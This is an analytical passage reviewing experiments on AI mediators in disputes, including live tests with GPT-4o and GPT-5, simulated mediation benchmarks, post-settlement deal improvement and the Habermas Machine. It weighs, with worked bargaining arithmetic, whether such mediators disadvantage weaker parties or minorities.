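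The slides of edX's *What can we learn from research?* report that in ordinary face-to-face mediation, supervisors were significantly more satisfied than subordinates and trusted the mediator more. In mediation with an online intake, neither difference was significant. The slides suggest that typing in private gives the less powerful person recognition and control, and makes it harder for the more powerful person to exert influence directly. This is plausible, since people with little power often hide their anger or withdraw when they have to face the person they are complaining about.

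However, each comparison involved fewer than 60 people, and a gap can be statistically significant in one group but not in another even if its true size is the same in both. Supervisors and subordinates could also report more similar satisfaction because the supervisors were less satisfied. The Albuquerque court study showed, too, that satisfaction is a poor guide to how favorable someone's terms are.

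Online divorce mediation shows a similar separation between process and terms. The edX slides describe 12 trained mediators who helped 80 couples draw up parenting plans entirely online. The partners had no direct contact, and the mediator edited their answers. About 76 percent reached a full agreement. *Computers work for women* (2013), a study of online-supported divorce mediation in the Netherlands, found that women rated the procedure and their personal treatment as fairer than men did, but that their ratings of the outcome's fairness did not differ.

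## How AI mediators suggest trades during a dispute

Once an AI mediator knows what each side wants, it can suggest trades while the parties are still arguing. It reads each new message and decides whether to step in with one of its own. In the main experiments, everyone shares one chat, so each party sees whatever the mediator suggests to the other.

### When to speak and what to say

Early tests covered only parts of this loop. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 disputes of four messages each and had both people and OpenAI's GPT-4o respond as mediators. The mediators chose from 13 kinds of intervention, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information or proposing a solution, and then wrote a message. Evaluators who didn't know which was which rated GPT-4o's choice of intervention as good as or better than the human's in 62 percent of cases,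 and its messages in 84 percent.

But neither the human writers nor the evaluators had any experience of mediation. The researchers had also decided in advance that it was time to intervene, and nobody replied to the messages. The evaluators tended to give the human writers lower ratings for proposing very specific solutions, so the ratings are a poor guide to who would be better at suggesting trades.

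In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could judge when to intervene. It read 1,782 recorded disputes one exchange at a time and rated from 1 to 10 how much each needed a mediator. Without knowing how the disputes ended, it gave an average rating of 5.5 to those the parties failed to resolve and 3.2 to those they resolved. In a smaller test, 71 of 106 observers preferred the model's interventions to those of novice human mediators.

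The same researchers then had novices mediate 98 live disputes between people, and worked out afterward when GPT-4o would have stepped in. Among the half of the novices whose timing was closest to GPT-4o's, 11 percent of disputes ended without agreement, compared with 29 percent among the other half. Calm disputes could explain some of this difference, which weakens it as evidence for GPT-4o's timing. In a calm dispute, neither the novice nor the model has much reason to speak, so their timing matches, and calm disputes probably end in agreement more often anyway.

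### A live test with human sellers

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, James Hale and Jonathan Gratch tested the whole mediation process with 164 people, who each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and had refused a refund. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to settle four issues: the refund (none, partial or full), the buyer's review, the seller's review, and apologies.

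GPT-4o played the buyer in every dispute. Talks in this scenario usually fail when the seller answers an angry buyer with more anger. Many human buyers don't show anger, so Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer to produce disputes that needed a mediator. About half of the talks failed, compared with about one in five when earlier researchers ran the scenario with two people. The results may therefore not carry over to disputes between humans.

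Each seller first divided 100 points among the issues. On average, sellers put 38.9 points on avoiding a refund, 30.3 on getting the buyer's review removed, 15.7 on keeping their own review up and 15.1 on receiving an apology. The AI buyer always put 57 points on the refund, 16 on getting the seller's review removed, 14 on keeping its own review up and 13 on an apology. The mediators saw both sides' points, so they did not have to learn anyone's priorities in a private interview or guess them from the chat.

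Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a novice human mediator recruited online, and 59 had none. After every message from the buyer or seller, GPT-5 mini, a small, fast model, rated from 1 to 10 whether the AI mediator should step in. Its instructions listed reasons to step in: hostility, deadlock, a misunderstanding, a demand the other side couldn't meet, or a request for help. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote the message. The human mediators had the same instructions and could also speak after any message. Once the parties had exchanged eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away. If either walked away, neither the seller nor the human mediator earned a bonus.

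With an AI mediator, 47.3 percent of disputes ended without agreement, compared with 58.0 percent with a human mediator and 54.2 percent with no mediator. With only about 50 disputes in each group, these differences were not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

The AI mediators suggested a trade after 38 percent of the disputants' messages, and the human mediators did so after 7 percent. The AI mediators did not step in much more often (7.1 times per dispute, compared with 6.2 for the humans), so that does not explain the difference. The AI mediators' suggestions were also more specific. One AI mediator offered two packages. In the first, the buyer would apologize, and the seller would take down its review and give a 20 percent store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey at the buyer's expense for a full refund, and both would post neutral updates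 to their reviews. One human mediator told the parties only that both would have to make some compromises.

The sellers also calmed down more after hearing from an AI mediator than from a human one. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated the share of negative emotion in their messages, which fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly with human mediators. The model's ratings agreed moderately with people's for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness. Calmer parties may find it easier to trade, but the experiment did not test whether calming the sellers led to better deals.

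### Did the suggestions raise joint gains?

Some sellers had more to trade with the buyer than others. Hale and Gratch measured this with a score they call integrative potential. If b is the list of the buyer's points for the four issues and s is the seller's, the formula is:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ × ‖s‖)

The numerator multiplies the two sides' points on each issue and adds the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two parties with identical priorities score 0, and parties who care about completely different issues score 1. The retailer and the supplier, who split their points 70–30 and 30–70, would score about 0.28.

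A seller with the average priorities would score only 0.08 with this buyer, because both would care most about the refund. A seller who put 60 points on getting the buyer's review removed, 20 on the refund and 10 on each of the other issues would score 0.44, because the seller could give a refund in exchange for the review's removal.

The researchers then tested whether the AI mediators' advantage in points over human mediators grew as integrative potential rose. The advantage in the seller's and buyer's combined points did grow, but the result just missed the usual .05 threshold for significance (p = .056). The increase was significant for the seller's points alone (p = .04) but not for the buyer's (p = .16).

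This is promising evidence that an AI mediator finds more trades than a novice when trades are possible. However, the comparison left out the disputes with no mediator, so we can't tell whether the AI mediator improved on what the parties would have managed alone. We also can't tell whether the trade suggestions caused the difference. The scores also depend on priorities that were not very stable. When sellers divided their points again after the dispute, their two sets of answers were only moderately correlated (0.58).

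### Why the result does not show that the mediator favored sellers

The AI mediator's estimated effects were fairly close for sellers and buyers, at 0.39 and 0.27 on a standardized scale, and Hale and Gratch did not report a test of whether they differed. The p-values alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the mediator helped sellers but not buyers.

The design would also produce a stronger pattern for sellers even if the mediator treated both sides alike, because only the sellers' priorities varied. Suppose the parties swap a full refund for the removal of the buyer's review and change nothing else. The buyer scores 57 points whoever the seller is, while the average seller scores 46 and the seller who cares most about the review scores 70. If the mediator makes this swap ten percentage points more likely with every seller, in disputes that would otherwise have failed and scored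 zero, the buyer's average score rises by 5.7 points with either seller. The score rises by 4.6 points for the average seller and by 7 for the seller who cares most about the review. Only the seller's benefit increases with integrative potential, even though the mediator has done the same thing in both cases.

Finally, the experiment didn't measure gains over realistic fallbacks. It gave both sides zero points if they walked away, which fits the loss of the bonus but not the story. In the story, a seller who walks away keeps the money and leaves its own review up, which are worth 54.6 points to the average seller. The buyer would still have its review up, worth 14. On that reckoning the seller is the stronger party, and the deals look quite different:

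| Outcome with an average seller | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 14 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| Full refund, buyer removes review | 57 | 46 | 103 |
| Partial refund, buyer removes review | 28.5 | 65.5 | 94 |

The full refund has the higher total, but it leaves the average seller worse off than doing nothing. Only the partial refund benefits both sides. A mediator that aimed for the highest total would therefore push a deal that a real seller had good reason to refuse. Unlike most tests of AI mediators, Hale and Gratch's experiment recorded each side's points, but it did not vary the fallbacks, so it can't show how the division would change if one side became stronger.

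### Tests with simulated parties

Researchers can run far more disputes if AI systems play the parties as well as the mediator. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) generated more than 14,000 simulated mediations from 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. The AI mediator receives each side's claims and the established facts, then drafts a proposal that cites the law. The parties then bargain over the proposal for up to five rounds.

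The researchers varied how the parties behaved. Mediation succeeded 11 percent of the time when every party was competitive and 97 percent of the time when every party was accommodating, meaning it put others' interests ahead of its own. Accommodating parties scored about as high for consensus as parties who compromised (75.5 versus 75.3 out of 100), but they were less satisfied (53.4 versus 58.7). Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus", in which people agree outwardly while their own needs go unmet.

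The rating scale may have encouraged this result. Its description of low satisfaction includes cooperating mostly to avoid conflict and accepting the outcome only outwardly. A model playing someone who always gives way might well pick that description. When a different model played the parties, the gap in satisfaction was still significant but only about two points.

In another version, only one party, chosen at random, was accommodating. This is closer to a weaker party facing a firmer one, and it could have shown which party gave up more to reach agreement. But Chen and colleagues averaged the parties' satisfaction, which would hide a result where the accommodating party was very dissatisfied and the other was very satisfied.

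*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic AI mediator with a "socially intelligent" one in six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, each with three to six parties. The generic mediator had simple instructions on when and how to intervene. The socially intelligent one first looked for misunderstandings, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication, and rated how urgently it should speak. It then came up with three possible strategies and used the one it rated highest. GPT-4.1 estimated how much the parties agreed at each point. The table shows how much agreement rose over the conversation, in percentage points.

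| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competitive | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The more elaborate mediator did best with competitive parties. When the parties avoided difficult topics, both mediators did worse than no mediator. Each figure is an average of only 30 conversations, so the smaller differences may be noise. Liu and colleagues also rated how well each intervention addressed the problems in the conversation, but these ratings had almost no correlation with whether agreement rose afterward. They suggest that a competitive party may reject even a good suggestion, and that good mediation sometimes brings hidden disagreements into the open, which temporarily lowers agreement.

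*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, June 2026) is the broadest of the simulated tests. AI systems searched the web for real conflicts, from hospital closures to international disputes, and rewrote them as role-playing scenarios with fictional names. The researchers kept 40 scenarios in which the parties reached no agreement in any of three trial runs without a mediator. Each simulated party had private priorities and a private fallback. The mediator saw only the shared background, the topics and the conversation, which made its task much harder than in Hale and Gratch's experiment.

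The main score is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes. If the parties would reach an agreement score of 0.4 on their own and reach 0.6 with the mediator, the mediator has closed 0.2 of the 0.6 gap to full agreement, or a third. The best of eight models, GPT-5.4 mini, closed 34.4 percent of the gap on average, and the worst closed 15.7 percent. The average was 41 percent for disputes over transactions and 17 percent for disputes inside organizations.

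These figures may understate what AI mediators can do. The researchers used the full GPT-5.4 to write the scenarios but tested only its smaller version as a mediator. The averages also include many deliberately difficult variations. On the unmodified scenarios, one model closed more than half of the gap.

In the benchmark, the two models that responded fastest when agreement dropped, Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B, were among the worst at closing the gap. They spoke on nearly a third of the parties' turns and first stepped in about a quarter of the way through. The two best models spoke on fewer than a quarter of turns and waited a little longer to step in. Interventions helped most early on when the parties were competitive or emotional, and later when there were three parties or a long history to consider.

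### What the simulations leave out

None of these tests varies the parties' relative power. Yun and colleagues vary the number of parties, their strategic posture, how emotional they are, their cultural identity, and the length of the history behind the dispute. The scenarios do include differences in power, because the instructions for writing them mention "power asymmetries" and leverage in the real conflicts. But the researchers don't measure those differences or compare versions of the same dispute in which the difference is larger or smaller.

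They also set the strategic posture in the background that all parties share, so either everyone is competitive or everyone is accommodating. Liu and colleagues likewise assign one style to the whole group. Neither team reports results for a competitive party facing an accommodating one, the pairing in which a mediator could most easily help one side at the other's expense.

None of the simulations reports each side's payoff either. They measure consensus, which would be just as high if the supplier gave up everything on delivery and half of the payment issue as it would be if the two companies made the full trade. Yun and colleagues' benchmark gives the simulated parties points for each topic but not for the options within a topic, and it describes their fallbacks in words. Someone would have to put numbers on the options and fallbacks before calculating how the parties divided the gains.

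### How pressing for consensus can cost the party that gives way

Suppose the retailer demands complete flexibility on delivery and half of the payment issue, which would give it 85 points and the supplier 35. The supplier wants the full trade, which would give each side 70 points. An AI mediator asks both whether they can compromise. The retailer refuses twice. The supplier says it might accept slower payment if it had to.

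A mediator trying to reach agreement quickly would naturally next ask the supplier how much slower it would accept. To do this, the mediator only has to identify which company is more likely to agree, even if it has no preference for the retailer and no information about which company is stronger. Each concession then becomes the starting point for the next proposal, and the two companies settle at 85 and 35. The supplier gains 25 points over its fallback instead of 60, and its share of the total gain falls from 75 percent to about 42 percent.

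The instruction to step in over unreasonable demands would not prevent this, because in Hale and Gratch's experiment it covered only demands that the other party "can't possibly meet". The supplier can meet the retailer's one-sided demand, since 35 points is better than its fallback of 10.

Some ways of scoring mediators could make the problem worse. Yun and colleagues judge each intervention by how much agreement rises over the next five turns. If a mediator asks a quiet supplier what it really needs, and the supplier says it can't wait 60 days to be paid, agreement will probably fall. The question would then count as a failure, even though it may have protected the supplier from a bad deal. A mediator trained to do well on such a score might learn not to ask such questions.

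No experiment has yet tested the prediction that AI mediators press the more willing party in this way, but what is known about human mediators makes it plausible. In Kydd's model, a mediator who cares only about a deal will tell a party to concede whether or not it needs to, and in the Albuquerque court study some mediators seemed too eager for a settlement. Chen and colleagues' finding that accommodating parties agreed readily and were less satisfied also fits the prediction, but doesn't prove it.

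A mediator that pushes hard for agreement may still help the weaker party overall if many disputes would otherwise have collapsed. The supplier would rather have 35 points than the 10 it gets if talks fail, and it has more to lose than the retailer from a breakdown. But the live experiment gives little support for assuming such a benefit, since the AI mediator did not significantly reduce the number of failed talks.

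How the mediator words its suggestions could affect who concedes first. A general appeal for compromise, like the one from the human mediator in the jersey dispute, leaves the parties to decide who compromises, and the more willing one will probably go first. A package that makes each concession conditional on another protects the supplier better. For example, the mediator could propose that the supplier be flexible on delivery only if the retailer pays within ten days. The supplier then knows what it will get in return before it gives anything away. The retailer can still refuse and ask for more, and whether the supplier then gets a good deal depends on what the mediator suggests next.

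## How an AI mediator can improve a deal already reached

A mediator can also look for a better deal after the parties have signed one. Howard Raiffa, a professor of managerial economics at Harvard, introduced this procedure in *Post-settlement settlements* (1985). The mediator's proposal replaces the first deal only if both parties accept it.

Suppose the retailer has used its stronger position to win three quarters of each issue, which gives it 75 points and the supplier 25. Both do better than their fallbacks of 50 and 10. But they divided both issues in the same proportion, without trading gains on one for gains on the other, so a mediator could still improve the deal for both. The mediator could not talk the supplier into repeated concessions, as it might during a dispute, because the supplier can always keep its existing contract.

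### Why disclosure may be safer after signing

Signing a deal first makes it less risky for a party to reveal what it wants. Yang and Nyarko give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. She hides her deadline while the price is open, since the seller could hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, she can reveal the deadline without driving the price up. The seller, who had avoided looking eager, can then admit that he wants a quick sale too.

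Yang and Nyarko's best evidence for this comes from an experiment on procurement auctions by Onderstal and Yang (2020). Suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most, and could recommend it or keep quiet. When that location was also the cheapest for suppliers, recommending it before the auction could drive the price down, while recommending it afterward let the winner keep the savings. Winning suppliers recommended it 94 percent of the time after the auction, but bidders recommended it only 42 percent of the time beforehand.

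Yang and Nyarko themselves also set out a pessimistic view. A post-settlement settlement is another negotiation, with the first deal as each side's fallback, and better fallbacks don't reliably lead people to reveal more. In Van den Abbeele and colleagues' lease experiment, well-informed buyers who had a fallback revealed less than those who had none.

Yang and Nyarko reply that disclosure at this stage has, at worst, no benefit. They are right that it can't worsen the signed deal, but the supplier could still lose most of the gain from improving that deal. If the supplier tells the mediator how badly it needs cash, and the proposal makes this obvious, the retailer could refuse and offer a version that keeps nearly all of the gain for itself. The retailer would also remember the information when the contract came up for renewal. Yang and Nyarko's argument works best when the parties will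 never deal with each other again and get a single proposal to accept or reject.

### Why earlier software rarely improved deals

Researchers tried the procedure with computers long before language models. *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System* (Kersten and Noronha, 1997) described Inspire, a website where pairs of people negotiated anonymously. In the paper's example, the parties were negotiating over bicycle parts and had to settle the price, delivery, payment and return of defective parts. Each user first rated the issues, the options and some complete packages, and Inspire used these ratings to score every possible deal. If the pair agreed on a deal that could be improved for one side without hurting the other, Inspire prompted both users to choose whether to search for better ones. If both said yes, it displayed several, and the pair negotiated again.

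Inspire could help users improve a deal they had already reached. One user, "misty", thought her opponent, "ldias", was hardening his position, so she quickly accepted his fourth offer. He had meant it as a concession, but it was worse for both of them than his third. Inspire then suggested better deals, the two users each made one more offer, and they ended with an efficient agreement.

But most users did not want to continue. More than 1,000 people negotiated on Inspire between December 1996 and March 1998. *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation* (Kersten and Mallory, 1998) reports that only 18 percent of those whose deals could be improved wanted to try. Gettinger and colleagues (2016) later studied 163 pairs on Inspire with inefficient deals. According to Yang and Nyarko, 52 of these pairs entered the post-settlement phase and 21 improved their deal, about one in eight of the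 163.

Results from another program, Negotiation Assistant, suggest that the difficulty was in the second round rather than in computer support itself. In Rangaswamy and Shell's *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (1997), 29 of the 68 pairs who used the program reached an integrative settlement, compared with 4 of the 34 who negotiated face to face or by email. But of 14 pairs who reached the program's post-settlement feature with an inefficient deal, six reopened it and only three improved it.

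Part of the problem was outdated information. Rangaswamy and Shell's participants said their preferences had changed while they negotiated, so the suggested packages no longer appealed to them. Inspire let users revise their ratings during the negotiation but not after it, because a later change could make the system's suggestions inefficient.

Users also had to bargain with each other again after reaching a deal, and Rangaswamy and Shell's participants said this brought back the uncomfortable part of the negotiation. Inspire's design probably made the discomfort worse, since some of the packages it displayed raised only one party's score, which gave the pair a reason to resume arguing about who got what.

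Kersten and Mallory argue that refusing an improvement can be rational. People may find the new division unfair, distrust a computer's proposal or simply want to be finished. A negotiator may not know how much she cares about being compassionate until she has met the other side, and a score calculated beforehand would not include this. An AI mediator should therefore not treat every refusal as a mistake. The supplier might well turn down a replacement worth 88 points to the retailer and 28 to itself, even though the existing deal gives it only 25.

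### Yang and Nyarko's experiment

A language model can avoid some of these problems. After people have signed, it can ask them what they want in ordinary conversation and write the new deal itself, so neither side has to face the other again. Yang and Nyarko tested this in January 2026 with 344 American adults, who negotiated in pairs by text chat. One person in each pair played a geography teacher selling a web domain bought by mistake, and the other played the small-business owner buying it. Either could make a binding offer with a price and any other terms. Participants earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the whole final agreement was for them. The instructions stressed that both could earn the bonus and were not competing for it.

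Pairs in the control group kept whatever deal they made. In the other group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately for three minutes. It had read the deal and the chat, but not the confidential instructions describing each participant's role. Participants could reveal as much of these instructions as they liked, even by copying and pasting. A second instance of GPT-4.1 then read both interviews and drafted a replacement deal, which each party accepted or rejected separately.

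Both parties accepted the replacement in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one accepted, and in one pair neither did. Participants rated several statements from 1 to 7 at the end:

| Average rating | Control group | With AI mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| Agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
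| Think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| Agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. The 0.74-point increase in satisfaction is a bit less than half a standard deviation, a substantial effect for a three-minute interview.

The proposals kept the price the same in 73 of 75 cases and lowered it in the other two. They all added other terms. Only 12 of the 75 first deals had contained any, and most of those just restated the price or who would own the domain. The added terms covered the timing of the sale and payment in 70 cases, and the logistics and fees of transferring the domain in 65. Fewer than half of the proposals gave assurances about the domain itself, such as its ownership.

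Yang and Nyarko conclude that the AI mediator routinely found Pareto improvements. They may be right, but acceptance of its proposals is weak evidence. The experiment gave no points for a faster payment or a promise to help with the transfer, so nobody can calculate what those terms were worth. Participants whose bonus depended on a good agreement also had reason to accept any deal that looked more complete. The 87 percent acceptance rate is not directly comparable with the 13 percent of Inspire pairs who improved their deals, because those pairs had to find a deal that scored higher on their own ratings.

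The control group had no interview, so part of the increase in satisfaction ratings may come from the attention people received or from hearing the proposal described as a win-win. Yang and Nyarko suggest that future studies give the control group a comparable conversation and use payoffs that can be scored.

The experiment provides even less evidence about who benefited. It did not vary the parties' power. The appendix compares acceptance by men and women (93 and 92 percent), but not by buyers and sellers, and the ratings combine both roles. An average increase of 0.74 points could mean that both sides were 0.74 points happier, or that buyers were 1.48 points happier and sellers no happier. Knowing whether the nine people who refused alone were mostly buyers or sellers would also help.

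New terms can favor one party even if the price stays the same. For example, a deal favors the buyer if it makes the seller pay the transfer fees and provide support afterward. Changing the price is also the easiest way to share the benefit of new terms. If quick completion were worth $400 to the buyer and caused the seller $100 worth of inconvenience, raising the price by $250 would leave each of them $150 better off. Without a price change, the seller would be worse off unless the deal included something else in return.

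### What an information fiduciary owes to both sides

Yang and Nyarko call their system an "Information Fiduciary". A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or trustee, whom the law requires to be loyal to the people they serve. The legal scholar Jack Balkin (2016) and others have extended the idea to companies that hold people's data. Yang and Nyarko use the term for a third party to which each side can confide sensitive information, under legal or technical constraints that stop anyone from using it against the side that disclosed it.

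Khan and Pozen (2019) object that a company that profits from its users can't be loyal to both them and its shareholders. They fear that the fiduciary label would do little except hold off stricter regulation. Tuch (2021) answers that fiduciary law often deals with people who owe duties to several parties, and that Khan and Pozen confuse a company's duties with those of its managers. Yang and Nyarko consider the objection weaker for their AI mediator because it serves two individuals in a single transaction and doesn't make money from their information.

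That was true in an experiment that the researchers ran and paid for. But a commercial service might mediate a thousand of the retailer's contracts and only one of the supplier's, which would give it good reason to keep the retailer happy even if it sold nobody's data.

Even a perfectly loyal mediator would face a conflict over how to divide the increase. Once the retailer and the supplier have made every useful trade, one can gain points only if the other loses some. A duty not to use the supplier's information against it rules out a replacement deal worth less than 25 points to the supplier. Yang and Nyarko's definition doesn't settle whether the duty also rules out a deal worth 26 when the mediator could have proposed one worth 50, because it leaves open what counts as using information against somebody.

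### Who gets the increase

The first deal gave the retailer three quarters of each issue. If the supplier gives up its remaining quarter of the delivery issue, it loses 7.5 points and the retailer gains 17.5. To break even, the supplier needs a little more than a tenth of the payment issue in return. The retailer could give up more than half of that issue and still break even. Any amount in between leaves both better off, so the efficient Pareto improvements range from 75 points for the retailer and 58.3 for the supplier to 89.3 for the retailer and 25 for the supplier.

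The Nash rule, which maximizes the product of the gains, can pick a deal from this range if the mediator treats the signed contract as the fallback. If t is again the fraction of the payment issue that the retailer keeps, the retailer's payoff is 70 + 30t and the supplier's is 70 − 70t. The product of their increases is:

(30t − 5) × (45 − 70t) = −2100t² + 1700t − 225

It is largest when t is 17/42, or about 0.4, which gives the retailer 82.1 points and the supplier 41.7. Each company gets half of the largest increase it could have had, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same deal.

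The weaker party's share in the table is still the supplier's share of the total gain over the original fallbacks of 50 and 10.

| Deal | Retailer's payoff (increase) | Supplier's payoff (increase) | Joint gains | Weaker party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deal | 75 | 25 | 100 | 38% |
| Supplier gets all of the increase | 75 (0) | 58.3 (33.3) | 133.3 | 66% |
| Nash, from the first deal | 82.1 (7.1) | 41.7 (16.7) | 123.8 | 50% |
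| Equal increases | 85 (10) | 35 (10) | 120 | 42% |
| Retailer gets all of the increase | 89.3 (14.3) | 25 (0) | 114.3 | 28% |

The supplier can refuse any deal that would leave it with less than 25 points, but every deal in the table meets that minimum. In the last deal, the AI mediator has raised joint gains and left no one worse off, but the supplier's share of the total gain has dropped from 38 to 28 percent.

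The first deal also limits what the mediator can do for the supplier. If the two companies had come to the mediator before signing anything, the Nash rule would have given the retailer 72.9 points and the supplier 63.3. The retailer already has 75, so it will not accept that split now, or the full trade at 70 each. It therefore keeps whatever it gained in the first deal by having other suppliers or by bargaining better.

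A mediator could still use the original fallbacks in the formula, while requiring that the change leave neither party worse off. It would then propose 75 points for the retailer and 58.3 for the supplier, which is as close as it can get to 72.9 and 63.3. In practice, the retailer would need slightly more than 75 to have a reason to sign. The same rule therefore gives the supplier about 58 points or about 42, depending on which fallbacks the mediator uses. If the mediator tells the parties only that it applies the Nash solution, they can't know which result to expect.

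### Whether a second round would change the first

This comparison assumes that the first deal would have been the same without the mediator. But parties who expect a second round might bargain differently in the first. If the mediator builds on the signed deal, a retailer that gets a better first deal also gets a better final one, so it might push harder in the first round.

A second round seems to give the retailer less reason to push for a better first deal, at least while the companies divide both issues in the same proportion. Under the Nash rule, any first deal that gives the retailer 50 to 58 points leads to the full trade at 70 each. Above 58, each extra point the retailer wins at first adds only about 0.7 to its final payoff and takes about 1.7 from the supplier's. Without a second round, it would add one point and take one, so the supplier has more reason to resist when there is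 a second round. If the companies deadlocked over the first deal, they would lose the second round as well.

More worryingly, the procedure could give the retailer a reason to change its demands and seek an inefficient first deal. It could insist on winning the whole payment issue and take only 64 percent of delivery. This first deal is also worth 75 points to the retailer, but it leaves the supplier with 10.7, barely above its fallback. The Nash rule would then produce a final deal worth about 85.2 points to the retailer and 34.5 to the supplier, instead of 82.1 and 41.7. The retailer would gain by first demanding slow payment, which it doesn't much want, and then trading quick payment for something it values more.

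Yang and Nyarko's experiment offers a little evidence on how people behave when they know an AI system will later look for improvements, because the instructions told everyone in the AI mediator's group this beforehand. Their first deals included terms besides price slightly more often than the control group's (16 percent of deals, compared with 10 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. If people had left the details to the AI system, their first deals should have included such terms less often. Yang and Nyarko did not test whether either side bargained harder over price. Their participants were also strangers in a short, single negotiation with modest stakes, and had no practice at exploiting the procedure, whereas a purchasing department that used it every week would have time to learn how.

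Expecting that a third party might settle a dispute can also make people more reasonable. In *Negotiation under possible third party settlement*, an economic experiment, people first produced something and then bargained over how to divide it. When a third party might decide the division, their first offers were more closely related to what each had produced, and they needed fewer rounds of bargaining. One explanation is that people had a fair idea of what a third party would consider just and saw little point in asking for much more. An AI mediator that starts from whatever deal the parties sign gives them no such reason to moderate their demands.

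If the mediator used the original fallbacks, meaning what each company could have had without any deal, the retailer would end up with 72.9 points whether its first deal gave it 50 or 70. It would therefore gain nothing by pushing for 70, and only a first deal worth more than 72.9 points to it would help. But the mediator would have to know these fallbacks, and the companies would again have a reason to exaggerate them.

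## How AI drafts shared statements for groups, and whether minorities count

Being outnumbered is a different weakness from having a poor fallback, and a person can have one without the other. However badly the supplier needs a deal, the retailer can't outvote it, because nothing takes effect until the supplier signs. In a group that decides by voting, people can lose without having agreed to anything. If seven of ten neighbors vote to close their street to cars, the other three have to live with the decision, even if they have a good fallback because they can afford to move.

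An AI mediator reads what each member of a group thinks about a question and drafts a statement for all of them to endorse. A statement that repeats the majority's opinion and ignores everyone else can still get a high average rating.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to each other. Each wrote to the machine in private, as in a series of caucuses.

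Members first spend five minutes writing their opinions, which average about 65 words. One language model then drafts possible group statements. A second model, the personalized reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the machine samples 16 drafts, holds a simulated election using the predicted rankings, and keeps the winner. It does this four times. The real members then rank the four winners, and another election picks one of them.

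Next, the members criticize the winning statement, again in private. The machine writes new drafts based on the opinions, the critiques and the first winning statement, and the members vote again. Finally, they choose between the first winning statement and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

Every election among drafts uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If the drafts beat each other in a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, the method traces chains of victories between each pair of drafts. It rates each chain by its narrowest victory and picks the draft whose chains are stronger than those leading back to it. Tessler and colleagues chose a method in which identical drafts do not split the vote, which is useful because language models tend to repeat themselves.

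The simulated election gives every member's predicted ranking the same weight, which Tessler and colleagues cite as a reason to call the machine fair. Equal weights help only if the predictions are equally accurate. If the reward model mispredicts the ranking of someone who writes very little or in nonstandard English, that person's simulated vote goes to a draft they don't want. They get a real vote later, but only on the four drafts that remain.

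### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105 for the human mediators), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

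Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than those written by novice mediators. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarized the opinions fairly. So the machine wrote more popular statements, but these ratings are not evidence that it was better at including minorities.

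Members preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the original between 64 and 68 percent of the time. To test whether this was just because they saw it last and had put more work into it, the researchers ran another experiment in which a machine wrote some of the later statements without access to the critiques. Members ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the critiques themselves helped.

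The process also changed people's minds. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. This score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. But groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the cause may be this style of mediation rather than anything particular to AI.

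The majority gained more from these changes, growing in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. If people had switched sides at random, minorities would have grown more often than majorities, since a majority has more members to lose, so the drift toward the majority is a little stronger than it looks. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved toward the majority because they had seen more statements leaning that way. But members can also learn where the others stand from a text presented as the group's view, and some may have given in without agreeing.

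Minorities sometimes won people over. The researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people demographically representative of the UK. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

### How much weight minority opinions carried

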